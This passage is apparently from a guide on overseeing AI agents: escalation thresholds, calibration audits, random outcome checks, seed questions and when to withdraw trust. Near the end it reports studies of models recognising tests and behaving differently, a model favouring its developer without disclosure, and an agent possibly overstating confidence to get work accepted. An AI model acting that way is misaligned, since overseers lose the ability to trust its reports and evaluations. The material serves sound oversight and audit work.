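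The information a reviewer should see may depend on why the AI was uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about AI that could prescribe without a doctor's approval. If the AI escalated a case because several treatments were reasonable, 71% wanted a summary of the options. If it escalated because it had seen too few similar patients, 37% wanted that summary and 47% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation. Withholding the recommendation also keeps it from anchoring the reviewer.

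### Who sets the threshold

Recalibration and the reviewer's success rate are matters of fact, but the ratio of L to r in the threshold formula depends partly on a judgement about how bad a failure is. The people who make that judgement may have an interest in how much review the rule requires. A developer looks better if its agent needs little review, while a reviewer who will be blamed for failures has reason to want more.

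Only 5.3% of the clinicians whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed would give AI companies the main responsibility for setting the threshold, while 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or similar bodies. No single option had a majority. When asked about a patient harmed by an AI's prescription, the clinicians also assigned more responsibility to organisations than to the doctor or the patient. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and many have a stake in the answer because they fear being held liable for an AI's mistakes.

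They also cared whether the threshold was based on calibrated probabilities. Most (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe without an escalation rule based on calibrated confidence. On a five-point scale, they rated an agent with such a rule safer than one with no escalation (3.7), and an agent with an uncalibrated rule less safe than one with no escalation (2.1).

An organisation can make its choice of threshold easier to challenge by recording how it weighs failures against unnecessary reviews, as well as the percentage. The finance team can dispute "A failed billing fix is as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews", whereas few people have a view on whether 98% is right. It also helps to agree on which failures count. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in three roles, and it labelled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. People might differ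 less or more than these simulated reviewers, but if an organisation doesn't state its standard, each reviewer is likely to apply a different threshold.

### Work to review at any confidence

Some work should go to a person however confident the agent is. The clearest case is work whose threshold is higher than the available record can support. If a failure would cost $1 million and a review costs $20, the threshold is 99.998%, or one failure in 50,000 tasks. Showing with 90% confidence that accepted work meets that threshold would take about 115,000 cases without a failure. An organisation with only 500 past cases can't distinguish an agent that meets it from one that fails once in 1,000 tasks and so loses the organisation an average of $1,000 per task.

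The same reasoning applies to new kinds of tasks, for which the overseer has no past outcomes, and to tasks where the model's past confidence had an AUROC near 0.5. It also applies to changes to the oversight system itself, such as the acceptance tests or the review rule. An error there can let later failures go unnoticed, so the potential harm has no obvious limit.

There is little evidence on where people would draw this line. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, more than 83% of clinicians opposed letting AI issue any new prescription, or renew a high-risk drug, without a clinician's approval. Support was highest for renewing low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with them. These answers did not depend on a stated confidence level, and they suggest that clinicians consider the type of action before the AI's confidence.

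Following those preferences literally would send almost every prescription to a clinician. Each category of compulsory review leaves reviewers with less attention for the doubtful cases, so an organisation should either keep the list of categories short enough for reviewers to read each item properly or hire more reviewers. If it can do neither, it should not delegate the work to the agent.

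## Auditing confidence reports over time

A review rule fitted to past outcomes can fail unnoticed. If the developer replaces the model, someone rewrites the prompt, or a team starts sending the agent harder tasks, the agent may still state 98% confidence while its success rate falls. In a periodic audit, the overseer checks whether a given stated confidence still corresponds to the same success rate as when the rule was fitted. The overseer records all the work, checks the outcomes of a random sample, and compares them with the stated confidence. A criterion written down beforehand determines when the overseer should stop relying on the agent's stated confidence.

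### What to record

For each piece of work, the overseer should save:

- the stated confidence, the corrected figure and the decision to accept, escalate or refuse, all before anyone knows the outcome
- the probability with which the audit selects such work for a check
- the result of any check, and the definition of success behind it
- the model version, prompt, tools and kind of task

The selection probability is easy to overlook and often impossible to reconstruct later. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends recording the provider and the numerical precision of the computation, because seemingly identical runs can give different results on different hardware.

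### Checking a random sample

Overseers mostly learn the outcomes of doubtful work, because that is the work someone reviews. Nobody examines accepted work unless a customer complains, so overseers count unnoticed failures as successes. They can correct for this by checking whether random samples of accepted and refused work succeeded. The accepted sample shows how many failures get through, and the refused sample shows how much good work the threshold holds back. These checks need to be more thorough than an ordinary review, which misses some errors. If a reviewer has corrected the work, the check should cover the version the agent originally submitted.

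Suppose an agent produces 2,000 billing fixes in a quarter. The overseer checks 5% of the accepted ones and 50% of the rest.

| Decision | Fixes | Checked | Failures found | Each counts as | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,600 | 80 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Escalated or refused | 400 | 200 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 280 | 64 | | 200 |

Dividing 64 failures by 280 checks gives a failure rate of 23%, which is far too high because doubtful work was sampled more heavily. Weighting each case by 1 divided by its selection probability corrects for this. A case sampled at 5% counts as 20 cases and one sampled at 50% counts as two, so the estimate is 200 failures in 2,000 fixes, or 10%. Average confidence, the Brier score and any new recalibration need the same weights.

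Large weights make the estimate noisy. A fifth failure among the accepted fixes would have raised it from 10% to 11%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, almost all of it from the 80 accepted fixes, so any further checks should start with those. Weighting can't correct for work that had no chance of being selected. The sample should be drawn only after the agent has finished and stated its confidence, so that the agent can't take more care over work it expects to be checked. Regular random checks also weaken any motive to avoid review.

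### How many checks are enough

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of finding no failures in n independent checks is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, the overseer needs enough clean checks to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/f checks. The exact number is 149 for a 2% failure rate and 2,995 for 0.1%. At the 90% confidence used for the review thresholds, a 2% rate takes 114 checks.

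An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 236 checks, and the overseer must choose it before starting. If the overseer checks 149, finds one failure and then continues to 236, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of approving one rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

A team that accepts 50 fixes a day and checks 5% of them needs about 60 working days to complete 149 checks and almost five years to complete 2,995. By then the developer will have replaced the model several times, so random checks can't realistically show that an agent meets a 99.9% threshold.

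### Testing each confidence group

Suppose the overseer checks 100 fixes that the agent rated at 95%, and 88 of them work. If the claim were true, the success rate in a sample of this size would have a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.022.

A success rate of 88% over 100 checks is 7 points below the reported 95%, or about 3.2 standard errors. The normal approximation slightly overstates the evidence when the expected rate is this close to 100%, but an exact calculation still gives only a 0.4% chance of 12 or more failures if the reported 95% is accurate. Three failures in 20 checks would be a lower success rate, 85%, but weaker evidence, because a model whose 95% reports were accurate would do at least that badly about one time in 13.

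Each group needs its own test because errors in different groups can cancel out. In this invented record, the average stated confidence and the success rate are both 79.4%.

| Stated confidence | Fixes | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 98% | 300 | 264 | 88% |

The billing rule accepts only the fixes in the bottom row, where 36 failures cost $36,000 and reviewing every fix would have cost $6,000. The overall measures don't show this loss, since average overconfidence is zero and the ECE is fairly low at 0.06. An audit should therefore test the group above the threshold first.

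A score can be well calibrated in every group and still not help anyone choose what to check. For example, a score that gives every task the overall success rate, like agent A's 60%, passes these tests but doesn't distinguish one task from another. It also stays the same when tasks get harder. An audit should therefore report AUROC beside calibration, and replay the review rule on the checked cases to see how well it would have worked. King and colleagues did something similar and found that, at high thresholds, using one set of confidence estimates was worse than accepting nothing.

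Some checks on confidence reports don't require knowing whether the answers were correct. Xia and colleagues compare the confidence a method gives to different answers, which should match when the answers mean the same thing and usually differ when they don't. An overseer could also have an engineer add a bug to a correct fix and see whether the agent's confidence falls. Within a day, this test can reveal that a score doesn't respond to errors, though it can't show that the score is accurate.

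### Choosing seed questions

Random checks are slow when failures take weeks to appear. Seed questions give quicker results because the overseer already knows the answers. For a coding agent, good seeds are past fixes whose outcomes are now known, drawn from many projects and presented in the same format as current work. They should be private and newer than the model's training data.

Specially constructed test cases can exaggerate a problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. On a test set that included deliberately sound and deliberately flawed proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On a wider pool, the difference was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. Planted faults are useful for checking that a model can spot a fault at all,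 but ordinary cases give a better idea of its usual behaviour.

Leaked seeds make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 30 of 100 seeds, gets all 30 right and states 99% confidence on them. On the other 70 it states 95% and gets 80% right. Across all 100 it appears 10 points overconfident, but on new work it is 15 points overconfident. The problem grows as developers train on more recent text. Zhang and Yang asked models to identify the proposals and verified the titles they gave. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% and its successor 29%. Asking a model whether it has seen an item isn't enough, since Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36% of the proposals but couldn't back this up. Recognition is a good reason to retire a seed, though it doesn't prove that the item was in the training data.

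### Seeds that fail together

Cooke's test of statistical accuracy, which also helps set the weights in the Classical Model, treats seed questions as independent, but they often aren't. If ten questions concern oil prices in different regions, one unexpected shock can push all ten answers above an expert's estimates, and the test counts that shock as ten separate surprises.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) measured the effect by simulating perfectly calibrated experts. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them. When dependence between seeds was fairly strong, it rejected 10% with 10 seeds, 26% with 30 and 62% with 100. The highest rate in any setting was 68%. Adding seeds increased the false rejections because the test counts each one as independent evidence.

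Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of seeds in Cooke's formula with an effective number, which is the actual number divided by a design effect. The expert with ten seeds and overly narrow ranges scored 0.002 on Cooke's test. If those seeds carry only as much information as five independent ones, the score rises to 0.057, and the case against the expert is much weaker. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three published studies on conflict and the economy had an effective number of 11 to 13. More elaborate versions of the correction still rejected about 6% to 13% of calibrated experts when dependence was strong. With only one set of answers, we can't fully tell whether the expert was biased or a single surprise affected many of the seeds.

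The same problem affects audits of agents. Suppose the 100 fixes rated at 95% came from ten code repositories, ten from each, and outcomes within a repository have a correlation of 0.2. A standard formula for grouped samples gives a design effect of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 checks provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The 7-point shortfall is then 1.9 standard errors instead of 3.2. The same correction applies to runs without failures, and 149 successes in one repository are weak evidence about the others.

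### Comparing stated belief with action

All these tests compare confidence with outcomes. Yamin and colleagues compare it with what the model does. If a stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about a case, its choice of action should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes.
2. Show the model the evidence for each case and ask for a probability.
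3. In a separate conversation, show it the same evidence and ask it to act.
4. Predict the outcomes from the probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and actions together, and compare the errors on cases not used to fit the predictions.

In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. When asked separately to diagnose the patients, it calls 40 ill and 60 healthy. The disease is present in 20 of the 40 it calls ill and 10 of the 60 it calls healthy. The model could tell the patients apart to some extent, but it gave them all the same probability.

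The test covered four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Two tasks used real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric expert had built for children with fever or persistent crying. The tested models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the model's action reduced the squared error of the predictions.

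| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A separate statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove it. Even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a fair amount about heart disease, though it left out little on average. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's good result on one kind of task applies to its other tasks.

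Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models became more likely to diagnose a condition as their stated probability of it rose. The models clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Llama moved in the opposite direction on fever, and the other six results were compatible with a weak link.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. Its stated probabilities vary from run to run, so an action from a second run can improve a prediction just by serving as another noisy reading of the same judgement. An overseer can allow for this by measuring how much a second stated probability would have improved the prediction.

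Passing these tests shows that, on the cases tested, the model acts as if it believes the confidence it reports. It doesn't prove the model is honest, because a model could report 98% to get its work accepted and then act as if 98% were true. Yamin and colleagues say their tests would not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent. A model can also report its confidence honestly, act consistently with it, and still be wrong.

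Varying a detail that should make no difference can reveal a bias that affects both a model's stated beliefs and its actions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, posing the question as a user considering an investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the company had influenced its answer. GPT models showed no such bias on this question. But coding agents built on Claude and GPT models gave higher marks to texts labelled as the work of more capable models, even though the same model had written all the texts. An overseer can test for this kind of bias by submitting the same fix under several authors' names.

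### Training models to act on their beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to train this consistency into six small open models. Each decision had two possible errors, each with a stated penalty. In one case, the penalty was 100 for supporting a student who didn't need it and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then dropped out, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1%.

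When the untrained models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points beyond sampling noise, even though the evidence was the same.

The researchers then trained each model on the probability it had given earlier, paired with the action that probability implied. This cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points. When the three strongest models also reasoned step by step, they contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions with payoffs in a familiar form. Unfamiliar kinds of payoff were harder, and on some, trained models did worse than untrained models that reasoned step by step.

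The training targets contained no true outcomes, so the method teaches a model to act on its beliefs whether or not they are accurate. After this training, a badly overconfident model could act consistently on its overconfidence. It would then more easily pass the test that compares its beliefs with its actions, and the overseer would learn less from that test.

### What should trigger a new audit

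Calibration can worsen when a model is upgraded. Hsiao used the same prompt to have successive models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Calibration error rose from 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.1% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 4.4% for GPT-4.1 to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy improved in both cases, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The prompt warned against overconfidence and asked the model to argue both sides. With a plainer prompt, calibration error was 9.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2% for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model had gained less from the extra instructions.

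Zhang and Yang show that a new version can fail in ways that recalibration can't repair. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is mostly a change of level. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific, sensible justification for each, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the fault. They propose an audit of about 200 calls that asks three questions in order:

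| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the score stopped separating good from bad? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run | Score everything again or keep the old version |
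| Has only the level moved? | More than 10% of items cross the cut-off | Recalibrate |

The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang chose after seeing some of their data. They then applied the same thresholds to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Of the 48 test items, 12.5% crossed the cut-off, so the rule required recalibration. In the wider pool, 33% crossed it, so the small audit identified the right kind of change but greatly understated its size.

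When a system gets a new prompt, tool or round of training, *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring the share on which their decisions differ. If 40 of 500 past tasks move between "accept" and "escalate", someone should read those 40. This measure misses changes in the work that leave the decision the same, so auditors should also check correctness. After fine-tuning, *Continual Calibration* (2026) recommends refitting confidence thresholds on a small set of reserved cases for each task, because confidence can become unreliable before accuracy falls.

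When the mix of tasks or inputs changes, an old confidence correction may still be better than none, but it is no substitute for a new one. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and then converted the text to capitals. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction reduced that error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. Longer conversations can matter too. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers shift its later confidence, in a direction that depends on the model.

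Providers can change hardware or settings without telling customers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* therefore suggests rerunning a fixed set of cases periodically, for example every quarter, even when nothing seems to have changed.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Seed questions are a poor guide if a model treats tests differently from real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked the models to tell them apart. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest score in its family. Because the models were asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what models notice unprompted.

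It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats noticing a test and acting on it as separate questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use, but this doesn't by itself show that the distinction affected their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

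Random outcome checks largely avoid the problem of the model recognising a test, because the overseer selects the work after the agent has finished it. They also provide a check on the seeds. Suppose 94 of 100 seeds rated at 95% succeed, but only 84 of 100 randomly checked live tasks with the same rating do. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The model may have recognised the seeds, the answers may have leaked, or the seeds may just be easier. Whatever the reason, the overseer should rely on the live result.

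### When to withdraw trust

The overseer should set the rule before seeing the results and allow for repeated testing. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the monthly rate to 0.4% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%. The example of 88 successes in 100 roughly meets that stricter monthly standard.

For high-stakes work, waiting for such strong evidence can be expensive. Suppose the overseer accepts 300 billing fixes a month at a stated confidence of 98%. If the true rate is 88%, accepting them costs $30,000 a month more than reviewing them all. At the break-even point of 98%, the two options cost the same on average. Even at 99.5%, reviewing them all costs only $4,500 a month more than accepting them. Two levels of response therefore make sense. After a weak warning, such as a result that chance would produce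 one time in 20, the overseer should send the affected group to review while collecting more checks. After a strong warning, the overseer should stop automatic acceptance and resume it only after dealing with the cause.

| Confirmed result | Response |
|---|---|
| The top group falls short, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate and apply the threshold to the corrected figures |
| The ranking is close to chance, or nearly all reports are the same | Stop using stated confidence to select work for review |
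| Confidence changes with an irrelevant detail | Remove the detail from the prompt, or get the estimate from another model |
| Seeds do much better than live work | Replace the seeds and disregard earlier passes based on them |
| Too few outcomes since a major change | Review the work, or keep the old version in use |

After refitting the correction, the overseer needs new evidence before trusting the reports again. The cases that exposed the problem can't show that the correction works, because results on them will usually improve once it has been fitted to them. A failure limit of 2% requires another 149 checks without a failure, chosen at random from work the new rule would have accepted.
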